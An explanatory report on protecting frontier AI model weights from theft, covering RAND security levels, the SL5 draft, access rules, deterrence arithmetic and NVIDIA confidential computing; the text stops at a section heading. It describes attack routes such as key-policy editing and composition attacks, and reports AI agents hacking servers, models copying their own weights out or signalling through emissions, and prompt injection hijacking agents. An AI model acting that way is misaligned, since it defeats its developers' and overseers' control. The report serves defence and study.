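# Protecting AI model weights from theft: controls on who and what can read them, and whether traceability deters thieves

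## What weight theft is, and what a control can do about it

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training. A language model turns a prompt into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in a fixed series of steps (the model's architecture) and turns the result back into text. Anyone who has the weights, knows the architecture and owns or rents enough processors can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell answers over the internet, while others, such as the Chinese company Moonshot, publish theirs for anyone to download. In weight theft, someone moves a copy of private weights out of the systems their owner controls, which security engineers call exfiltration.

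An owner can try to keep thieves from reading the weights at all, and can also make reads traceable in the hope that the risk of exposure deters them. It is much clearer how to build the tracing than whether it deters thieves, and its deterrent effect depends a good deal on who the thief is.

### A copy that nobody can recall

"Theft" is a slightly odd word here, because the owner still has the original and may not notice the loss. A developer can't disable stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a company changes a leaked password, because the weights run on any suitable machine without contacting the developer. Anyone who has a copy can also make more.

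Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (pieces of words) once the weights exist. Those models are old now, but the figures illustrate how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

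Stealing a model's weights lets the thief escape most of the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that nobody monitors a model running on the thief's own machines, and that a little further training removes the refusals the developer trained in. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case of the oversight that a developer loses when its weights are stolen. In 2026 Anthropic found users working with its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. It could do so partly because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees.

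Distillation is different from weight theft, though politicians often call it theft too. A distiller sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. This produces an imitation without obtaining the original's weights, so restricting access to the weights does not prevent it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling American models.

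A copy of the weights is large, but a fast connection can transfer it in minutes or hours. The biggest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. A connection of 10 gigabits per second transfers that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Three trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 6 TB, which the same connection transfers in 80 minutes.

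RAND counts the weights' size as an advantage for the defender, since a terabyte being transferred is easier to spot than the architecture, which an engineer can memorize. That seems right, but 13 minutes is not long for a person to see an alert, work out what it means and cut the connection, so the size helps only where it triggers an automatic limit or alarm.

### Where the weights can be read

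Before a model can run, its weights have to travel from a disk to a processor, and someone may be able to read them in usable form at several points on the way. Defenders protect this route with standard cryptography, including encryption, hashes and digital signatures. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a short secret number, can restore it. Defenders can therefore protect a terabyte of encrypted weights by protecting a key of a few dozen bytes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so two parties can check that they have the same file by comparing hashes. Only the holder of a private key can produce a digital signature for a given message, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This shows where the message came from and that nobody has altered it.

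The route begins in storage, where the developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate key management system. A thief who copies only the encrypted file gets nothing useful. The weak point is usually a forgotten backup, an unencrypted version left over from training, or the rules on who may use the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who gets the weights without breaking the encryption. The attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights, looks up which key protects them, edits the policy to give themselves permission to decrypt, and decrypts the weights.

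From storage the weights cross a network to the server that will run the model. Ordinary network encryption covers this stretch well.

The weights then arrive in host memory, the server's main memory, where the protection stops on a conventional machine. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a running program's data sits there unencrypted and the operating system can read it. So can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers) and anyone with privileged access. The owner cannot simply leave the weights encrypted, because the processor has to multiply by their true values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it not yet usable at the scale and speed that large models need.

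The multiplication happens on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a separate chip that receives the weights over a set of wires called a bus. On a conventional server, the weights cross the bus unencrypted. NVIDIA, which makes most of these chips, offers a mode in which software encrypts data before it crosses the bus and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. The weights then stay in the GPU's own memory, in usable form, for as long as the model is answering questions. Debugging tools that dump the contents of memory are one way to read them there.

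A popular model follows this route on many servers at once. It also exists in places that don't serve customers. RAND lists training, research, internal use and installations at other organisations as separate environments to protect, each with its own staff and software.

### Four jobs for a control

A security control can prevent someone from reading the weights, limit what leaves the system after a read, detect that something is wrong, or attribute the theft to someone. Vendors and policy papers tend to call all four "protecting the weights", which obscures how differently these controls work once a thief is inside the system.

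Only prevention leaves the thief with nothing. In an NVIDIA reference architecture for running private models on a customer's premises, for example, the developer ships the weights encrypted. The customer's hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code and configuration it is running. A key-release service checks the attestation and hands over the key only if it passes. The weights then become readable inside protected memory that the customer's own administrators are not supposed to be able to inspect.

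Theft is harder to prevent when the thief has permission to read the weights. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an illustrative calculation. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full read access and is 98% sure that each one won't leak the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. The calculation assumes that the employees decide independently, and the 98% is not an estimate, but it is still a strong argument for reducing the number of people with read access before adding more sophisticated controls.

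Limits on outgoing data can still slow a thief after the controls meant to prevent access have failed. Reducing the speed of a building's only outgoing connection from 10 gigabits per second to 10 megabits per second lengthens a 13-minute transfer to nine days. Unlike most other controls, such a cap works the same against a hacker and a trusted engineer.

Detection is most useful while the weights are still being copied out. Someone who reads a log a month later may learn how the theft happened, but the weights are already gone. Such delays are common. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers planted a back door in widely used network-management software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the intruders were inside their victims' systems for an estimated 14 months before anyone caught them.

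Attribution, the last of these purposes, identifies who took the weights. One mechanism can serve several purposes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key that decrypts the weights, so that illicit uses can be tracked down. If the log is connected to an alarm, it can also detect those uses. It still doesn't stop anyone from reading the weights, so an owner who wants to make them harder to take needs a different control.

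### Three meanings of "we know where it came from"

Attribution itself covers three claims that call for different evidence.

Lineage attribution means showing that a suspect model derives from a particular original. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* describes a simple method in which the developer trains the model to give a distinctive response to a secret phrase, then enters the phrase into the suspect model and checks for that response. The test requires access to the suspect model, so it works if the thief publishes or sells the model but not if an intelligence service runs it privately. A positive result also does not show who took the weights.

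Copy attribution means showing which recipient's copy leaked. For example, a developer that supplies ten customers could make a different pattern of tiny, harmless changes to the weights in each copy. If a file with the seventh customer's pattern appears online, it came from that customer's copy. The customer may have leaked it, or an employee or a burglar may have stolen it.

Actor attribution means naming the person or state responsible, and it normally takes access records, devices, messages and investigators. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* describes a case from October 2026, when the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He had also been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. The charge is not a conviction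 and concerns eavesdropping rather than weights, but it shows that actor attribution takes the form of a named individual and a court filing.

Courts and sanctions offices need an actor. A developer can have flawless proof of lineage and still have nobody to punish.

### When a thief is deterred

There are two ways to discourage an attempt. Deterrence by denial makes success look unlikely. Deterrence by punishment makes a later penalty look likely, and this is where attribution comes in. In the simplest model, a thief holds back when

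expected gain < p × penalty,

where p is the chance of ending up punished:

p = P(detected) × P(attributed if detected) × P(punished if attributed).

"Attributed" here has to mean actor attribution. The figures below are invented, purely to show how the multiplication behaves.

| Illustrative case | Detected | Attributed if detected | Punished if attributed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
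| Perfect attribution | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Punishment in half of attributed cases | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Perfect attribution, which no technology offers, would raise the thief's risk from 3% to 5%. To deter a thief who expects to gain $100 million, the penalty would have to be worth $3.3 billion at 3% risk, or $2 billion at 5%. No one could extract either sum from an individual. The chance of punishment is the lowest factor in the chain, and improving the other factors cannot make up for that.

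However, the factors may not be independent. Better attribution might also raise the chance of punishment, because a prosecutor has a stronger case with a signed, unalterable record of who received the key than with only a suspicion. If perfect attribution lifted that chance from 0.1 to 0.3, p would reach 0.15. The argument for provable attribution therefore depends mainly on how far proof raises the chance of punishment, which is more a question about courts and governments than about cryptography.

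Legislators have tended to focus on the formula's other term, the size of the penalty. The House committee on China called for penalties "severe enough to deter" model extraction, meaning distillation, in a report described in The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In the formula, multiplying the penalty by ten has the same effect as multiplying p by ten, and either change has little effect while p is close to zero.

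Denial lowers the other side of the inequality, the expected gain, which is the value of the weights times the chance of getting them. Suppose the weights are still worth $100 million, the penalty is equivalent to $1 billion and, for simplicity, failed attempts carry the same risk of punishment as successful ones. With p at 0.03, the thief gives up once the chance of success falls below 30%. With perfect attribution, the threshold is 50%. In its summary of the study, RAND (2024) gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software, and the most capable states more than 80%. Those estimates cover only one step of an attack on a company with basic defences, so they cannot be used as the overall chance of success. They do suggest that defences more than strong enough to deter an amateur may still leave a state with an expected gain well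 above its expected penalty.

Nobody can estimate p from experience. Few thefts of frontier weights are publicly known, and by 2024 RAND could count one leak of a leading model, arguably two. This is weak evidence of safety, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

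### What the formula leaves out

Thieves act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Logging therefore deters employees only if they believe it is happening, and a false notice of logging might deter them too. RAND's recommended measures against insiders include making staff aware that the company monitors their interactions with the weights. Only experiments can settle how much this awareness changes behaviour.

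State backing changes nearly every factor in a thief's decision. A government can shelter its hackers from arrest, which makes punishment very unlikely, and it may value the weights for non-financial reasons. But Banerjee, in what he calls a hastily written post, argues that a state would face diplomatic consequences and tighter security if it were found out. He also doubts that stolen weights are worth much to a state if openly published models trail the best private ones by only a few months, unless the stolen model is unreleased and speeds up the state's own AI research. Nevo, however, told Rodriguez and Harris that a theft could still give the attacker years of advantage.

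Denial is also weakest against states. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, said on the record that the companies are not even fully at level 3.

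Some thieves make no such calculation. A reckless one never thinks about arrest. An ideological one may want to publish the weights online, in which case detection is certain and part of the purpose. An employee facing extortion weighs the penalty against the blackmailer's threat, and prison may look like the milder option. Banerjee adds that the thief could be the model itself, copying its own weights to machines that nobody monitors. CBS News mentions OpenAI agents that hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they did not steal their own weights. Fines and prison terms cannot deter a program, so an owner worried about that kind of thief has to rely on preventing it from reading the weights, limiting what data can leave and noticing the theft in time to stop it.

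## The RAND and SL5 standards: rules on who may read the weights

Training, testing and running a model all require access to its weights, so an owner who wants to prevent theft by controlling reads has to start with the people and programs that do this work. The most detailed public rules on who may read the weights come from RAND and from a group of security engineers who have begun to turn RAND's highest level of protection into a standard.

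### Five kinds of attacker

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as breaking in through outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, tampering with a supplier's equipment or carrying out an armed attack on the building. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level (SL1 to SL5) is the protection needed to stop the matching class.

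States make up the top two classes, which differ greatly in scale. RAND describes a standard state operation as up to roughly 100 specialists working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation may involve 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for several years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these larger operations.

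The experts also estimated how likely each class is to succeed with each kind of attack on an average technology company with basic security. Three of their estimates matter most for rules about access.

| Attacker | Level | Bribing or recruiting an insider | Getting its own candidate hired | Finding a less secure copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | SL1 | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% |
| Professional hackers, opportunistic | SL2 | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% |
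| Crime syndicates and insiders | SL3 | 60–80% | up to 20% | 40–60% |
| States, standard operation | SL4 | 60–80% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| States, top-priority operation | SL5 | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |

Each figure pools the experts' opinions on only one step of a theft. They disagreed most about states and about attacks through people, so no single estimate deserves much trust. Still, the experts thought a crime syndicate was about as likely to succeed in bribing an insider as an ordinary state operation. A company with no state enemies should therefore expect that someone with access might sell it.

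RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding with the attack it counters. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Serious rules about who may read the weights therefore begin at SL3. RAND also recommended two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to hold if all the others fail.

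The 2024 levels were rough benchmarks. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* turned one of them into a list of 262 controls. RAND adapted the list from Special Publication 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible, and RAND designed them for a company to introduce in stages within six to 12 months.

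SL5 is much further off. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could currently achieve it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of its requirements, published on behalf of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. The online edition (2026), updated in June, lists 43 controls in 10 families, compared with 262 controls for SL3. The shorter list doesn't make SL5 easier, because it covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, and a company would also need most of the controls from existing high-security government standards.

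### A researcher asks for a checkpoint

Training programs save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crashed run can resume without starting again. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, and argues that existing standards don't do enough to control access to the systems that store checkpoints.

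Suppose a model got worse at arithmetic halfway through its training, and a researcher needs the checkpoint from just before the decline to find out why. The steps below follow RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3, except where a higher level goes further.

The company keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and serving customers, rather than on shared drives. It keeps less secure software off those machines, and employees can't make their own copies. These rules stop a thief who hopes to find a forgotten duplicate, which appears from the table to be a fairly easy attack. They don't stop a thief who has permission to use the central copy. They also work only if the company knows where all its checkpoints are, since a thief could take a single stray one instead.

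The company then checks whether she is on the list of authorised readers. RAND suggested three limits:

- no more than 100 people who can run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out
- no more than 50 who can work on the weights directly, on an isolated network
- no more than 20 who can make copies

A short list of people allowed to read the weights keeps out curious colleagues, as well as hackers who have taken over a laptop in the marketing department. In Nevo's illustrative calculation, each reader has an independent 2% chance of leaking the weights. Cutting the list from 50 people to 20 lowers the chance of at least one leak from 64% to 33%, which is still very high.

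Vetting is supposed to reduce the 2%. For SL3, RAND suggests that the company run background checks on everyone and screen people with access to the weights every six months. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff for SL5. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. In the upper tiers, the company also interviews candidates and their references, restricts second jobs, and requires employees to report foreign contacts and travel. It rescreens the top tier only every 13 months, less often than RAND suggests for SL3, but monitors those people intensively in between.

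Vetting can catch an applicant with a suspicious past, but it is much less useful against someone who joins honestly and later falls into debt or faces threats to their family from a foreign government. Colleagues may notice the change. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports training staff to report concerns. But apparently nobody noticed anything in the other 60% or so, and the figure leaves out thieves who were never caught.

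The researcher's permission also expires unless she renews it periodically, because nobody at SL3 has permanent access. This helps against a former employee, or a hacker who steals her login and tries it months later, but not against a thief who acts before the permission expires. With a fast connection, the theft could take less than 15 minutes.

### A second person has to agree

Putting the checkpoint on the research machines copies all of it, so RAND's benchmark requires several people to approve that particular copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights need at least two approvers, and security staff review other sensitive actions before they happen.

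Two-person approval has a large effect on Nevo's numbers. With 20 people who can make copies and a 2% chance that each is willing to leak, the chance that at least one is willing is 33%. The chance that at least two are willing is

1 − 0.98²⁰ − 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.06,

or about 6%. Even that is probably too high, since two willing thieves would still have to find each other, and sounding out a colleague is risky. On these assumptions, requiring a second person does more than cutting the list from 50 to 20.

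The calculation covers only thieves who need an accomplice. A researcher with a plausible project can deceive an honest approver, and an approver who sees thirty requests a day may stop reading them. A hacker who controls two employees' accounts can request access with one and approve it with the other. Emergency overrides are another weak point, so RAND insisted that nobody should be able to bypass the second approval, whether by forcing a change through or by opening the files some other way.

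Higher levels close some of these gaps. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access waits at least 24 hours before taking effect, so a hacker can't propose and approve it while employees are asleep. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues want technical enforcement, for example by splitting a secret between two people so that neither part works alone. At least one of the two people must come from the most heavily vetted tier. They also want two authorised people present at all times in the rooms that house the machines.

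### Using the weights without reading them

Once approved, the researcher can access the checkpoint, but she may not need to see the weights themselves. SL3 prohibits even authorised users from reading the weights directly, unless they work on an isolated network. RAND offered three ways for people to work under that rule.

The most restrictive option is a small set of functions that the security team has checked. One function takes the researcher's input, runs the model and returns the last layer's output. Another takes the corrections she wants at the last layer and works backwards to those needed at the input. She can do a good deal of fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) with these two functions without seeing any weights.

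Such functions are hard to check. A function that returns one weight by its position looks harmless, but a program that calls it a trillion times copies a trillion-parameter model. RAND warns that an engineer could also extract the weights through a function that runs the model and returns an error score calculated with a formula the engineer chooses. Thiergart and colleagues call thefts that combine individually permitted operations "composition attacks" and say that current commercial AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them.

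The researcher could instead run any code she likes on a server that releases very little data, which relies more on that limit than on trust. Or she could work freely on a network with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may bring in a phone or a storage device. A thief in that room can carry out only what fits in their memory or on paper, if the search at the door works.

These rules slow research down, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether the slowdown was worth it. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to read them falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND replied that better interfaces ease the conflict, because people who can do their work without reading the weights don't need authorisation.

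That reply is convincing for serving customers and for routine fine-tuning, but less so for the researcher and her arithmetic problem. She probably wants to look inside the model while it calculates, and RAND noted that popular software for debugging and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) fails the SL3 rules because it gives full access to the weights. She would then have to work in the isolated room, which RAND conceded is more expensive and hard to scale. RAND's experts also gave widely varying estimates of how much the stricter measures would reduce productivity, so a company that adopts them can't be sure how much it will lose.

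SL5 would make work even harder. Thiergart and colleagues would put the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Nobody could write and run code interactively inside an enclave. Each program would have to pass tests and be digitally signed before it could run there. An enclave would also have to fit in one building, which may rule out training a model across several sites. However, researchers could still experiment quickly outside the enclaves. The task force isn't asking companies to work this way now, but it wants them to be able to switch within six months of deciding to.

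Someone other than the researcher then has to check what she did, because a thief who can edit the access log can remove the evidence. At SL3, security staff inspect samples of the traffic to and from the weights, and software looks for unusual activity. The company may also plant fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm when anyone opens them, without telling most employees where they are. RAND reports that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

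### When the reader is a program

The researcher may well give part of the job to an AI agent, a program that writes and runs code on its own to complete a task. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 apply to people. If she runs fifty agents under her own account, the list still shows one reader. For the list to show everything that can read the weights, a company would have to give each agent its own identity, with narrower permissions and an earlier expiry date than hers.

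Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out, or that an attacker has compromised, as a distinct form of insider threat. They think defences against state attackers already address much of this threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to it.

Some controls designed for people, such as interviewing references and the threat of losing a career, have no obvious equivalent for an AI agent. Two-person approval adds little protection if one copy of a model approves another copy's request, since both have the same flaws and may be fooled by the same trick. The second approver would need to be a person, or at least a quite different system. Interfaces that hide the weights work much better for agents than these controls do, because they restrict every caller in the same way, whatever its motives.

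The SL5 draft relies mostly on separation. AI models can invent experiments and write the code for them, but that code runs on confined machines outside the weight enclaves, so an agent can do research without being able to read the weights. The model that drives the agent still has to run inside an enclave, and its answers have to come out. The draft requires shielded racks partly because an advanced model might signal to the outside by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

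Agents also read outside text, where an attacker can hide instructions. An agent that nobody had reason to distrust could then start working for the attacker, much as an employee can fall for a fraudulent email. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes screening. They concede that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers.

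### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this the leading companies do. When RAND published its levels in 2024, several developers had voluntarily promised stronger security for more capable models, but RAND found that their policies did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint.

Some of the companies' security chiefs have since helped with the strictest version. Thiergart and colleagues thank Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. They note that being listed doesn't necessarily mean a person endorses the whole document. It also doesn't show that the person's employer follows it.

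The most specific public claim is still the Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. The report relied on two unnamed people, which is thin evidence for a fairly precise grade. Reuters could not verify their account, and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

If the grade is right, the vulnerability to state hackers that made the headlines is unsurprising, because SL3 isn't meant to stop them. Falling just below SL3 is more worrying, because the measures that separate it from SL2 are largely those against insiders. A company that falls short of SL3 may therefore lack some of the controls that would stop its own staff from stealing the weights.

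It is also unclear what a company must do to qualify as SL3. RAND described its 2024 levels as an aid to judgement, not a compliance regime. The Reuters account carried by Daily Sabah did not identify who made the assessments, and did not specify whether they used the 2024 benchmark or the 262 controls from August 2026. A company could also implement 261 of those controls and still lose its weights through the one it left out. RAND similarly warned in 2024 that an insecure extra copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system, and that spending more on software security doesn't make up for a weak door.

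The best safeguard against box-ticking is to try to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends that a well-funded outside team of expert hackers attack the system with full knowledge of its design and code, using real employee credentials to imitate an insider. At SL4, the company also regularly tries to extract the weights itself. A failed attempt by a good team is much better evidence of security than a completed form, though it covers only the attacks the team thought of.

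RAND's security levels are not binding, so somebody also has to make companies run such tests and act on the results. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, RAND identified four elements that a compliance regime needs, including leadership.

Official standards specific to AI are at an earlier stage. In January, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline for one of its planned AI overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of controls to particular uses. This overlay covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), so it is only loosely related to protecting the weights of a frontier language model. NIST was still asking for comments on the outline's structure and on the timetable for the whole series. It also proposed to assume that an organisation already has NIST's controls for moderate-impact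 systems in place.

### Holding out against a top-priority operation

Perhaps no organisation can use a file every day and also keep it from a state that wants it badly enough. Opinions among RAND's experts ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone to the claim that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top-priority state operation. RAND cautiously defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations.

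The pessimists have a strong case. A state that has already paid to find a secret flaw in common software can use it against another target at little extra cost, so attacking an AI company costs less than developing the attack. The state can also combine hacking with wiretaps, recruited staff and tampered equipment. RAND thought in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, likewise acknowledges that current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5.

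The main defense is to take the weights off the internet. The network in the SL5 draft has no external connections and no public users. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, which would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Isolation makes the weights easier to protect, but a company that sells answers from a model has to keep working copies on servers that customers can reach. RAND exempted those copies from full isolation and called for research into special hardware that would let a company serve such a model and still meet SL5. Until that hardware exists, the claim that SL5 can withstand attacks by the most capable states applies mainly to models used only inside the company.

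People would remain a weak point even there. RAND's experts estimated that a top-priority operation would have more than an 80% chance of getting its own candidate hired at a company with basic security, and private employers can't investigate applicants the way an intelligence service can. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether private vetting can ever be enough, or whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. He expects it to protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers and to give the United States the option of securing them against the most capable states.

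Even if a company kept its weights safe, the methods behind the model would still be exposed. In a later report on protecting these methods, RAND notes that a company can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A state that fails to get the weights might steal the methods instead and, if it has the processors, train its own model.

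The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the present path, AI research will probably become automated before anyone reaches SL5, so the models that most need the strongest protection would be built before it is available.

A company at SL3 can act sooner to address a gap in its own rules. The lists, approvals and interfaces restrict only people who follow the company's procedures, but the administrator of an ordinary server can bypass them and copy the weights straight from memory. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that the next step should be confidential computing, which uses hardware to hide the weights even from the people who run the machine.

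## Encrypted GPUs: keeping the machine's operator from reading the weights

When a developer rents GPUs from a cloud company, the company's administrators control the operating system of the server that holds the developer's weights. A hacker who steals an administrator's password gains the same control. Encrypting the stored file doesn't stop either of them from reading the weights once the server has loaded the weights and the key.

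Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware that the operating system can't read and where debugging tools don't work. The developer releases the decryption key only after checking the TEE's attestation.

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial version for GPUs in its Hopper generation and kept it in the next, Blackwell. Much of the system is secret. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out parts of it by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100, a Hopper GPU, and comparing them with the company's patents.

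### Loading a model onto an H100

Suppose the encrypted weights are in cloud storage and the developer wants to run them on one H100. The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine, an isolated share of the server, using a processor feature that Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV. A circuit in the processor encrypts everything on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using a temporary key unique to each confidential virtual machine. An administrator who dumps that memory therefore gets scrambled data.

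Any sufficiently privileged program inside the virtual machine can still use the weights, so the developer has to trust all the software it installs there, as well as Intel or AMD.

The GPU starts up separately. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip at the factory, and the chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU's driver, which runs in the virtual machine, then establishes a shared secret with the chip through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which prevents anyone listening from learning the secret. Both sides derive their encryption keys from this secret.

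A Diffie-Hellman exchange doesn't show who is at the other end, so the developer also needs attestation. The processor and the GPU each sign a report containing measurements, which are hashes of the code and settings they started with. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service compares these reports with a list of known good values. NVIDIA makes the chip, signs its firmware and runs the service that checks both, so a developer who doesn't trust NVIDIA gains little from the arrangement.

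A driver setting that NVIDIA calls the ready-state records whether the check succeeded, and programs can run on the GPU only after it succeeds. Attestation identifies the code that started but can't show that the code is free of flaws. It also usually happens only once, at startup, so it won't detect a hacker who breaks into the virtual machine an hour later.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the virtual machine then gets the key that decrypts the weights. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. If a thief copies a genuine attestation and presents it from another computer, only the original virtual machine can decrypt the reply. If the service logs each release, there is also a record of which machine received the key.

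The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights, but it has to encrypt them again before sending them to the GPU. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver puts the encrypted data in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. Anyone who controls the server can read the buffer, but they will see only encrypted data. The GPU then copies the data from the buffer and decrypts it.

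This step uses AES-GCM, a standard cipher, with a 256-bit key, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The cipher mixes a counter into each message, so the same data looks different every time, and adds a tag that reveals any change. Both ends keep their own count, so a recorded message fails to decrypt if someone sends it again. This protects the weights from a bus analyser, a common debugging device that engineers plug in between the processor and the GPU to record all traffic.

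Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the chip has to prevent others from reading them. It denies the server access to a protected region of memory and disables a debugging connection on the board. It also restricts the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for remote repairs, to basic information about the card's health. It turns off performance counters because their readings can reveal something about what a program is doing. NVIDIA offers a development mode that turns the counters back on, so a key service should probably not release valuable weights to a GPU in that mode.

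### Is the GPU's memory encrypted?

Descriptions of confidential computing often suggest that the GPU's memory is encrypted. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), says the technology enables encryption of data while a computer processes it in memory. That is accurate for the processor's memory, but NVIDIA's white paper is vague about the GPU's. It says the technology protects data in use and describes the encryption of the bus at length, but it never plainly says that the GPU encrypts its own memory. One sentence, in a passage about attacks that shut a machine down, mentions keys for encrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could refer to stored data or to data on its way in.

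Gu and colleagues state more clearly that code and data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while it works on them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, agree that only access rules protect this memory. They argue that encrypting it would slow the GPU too much, since it rereads the weights for every piece of text it produces. They cite an earlier paper by Gu's group, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Still, the weights are probably unencrypted in a Hopper GPU's memory, and nothing in the white paper's account of Blackwell suggests that the newer chips differ.

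Leaving the GPU's memory unencrypted makes little difference against most thieves. If NVIDIA's access rules have no flaws, they stop an administrator who attacks through software. A thief with a laboratory would have to reach memory chips sealed in the same package as the GPU, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the hardware. But without encryption as a second barrier, a single error in the access rules could expose the weights in usable form.

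### Eight GPUs and the links between them

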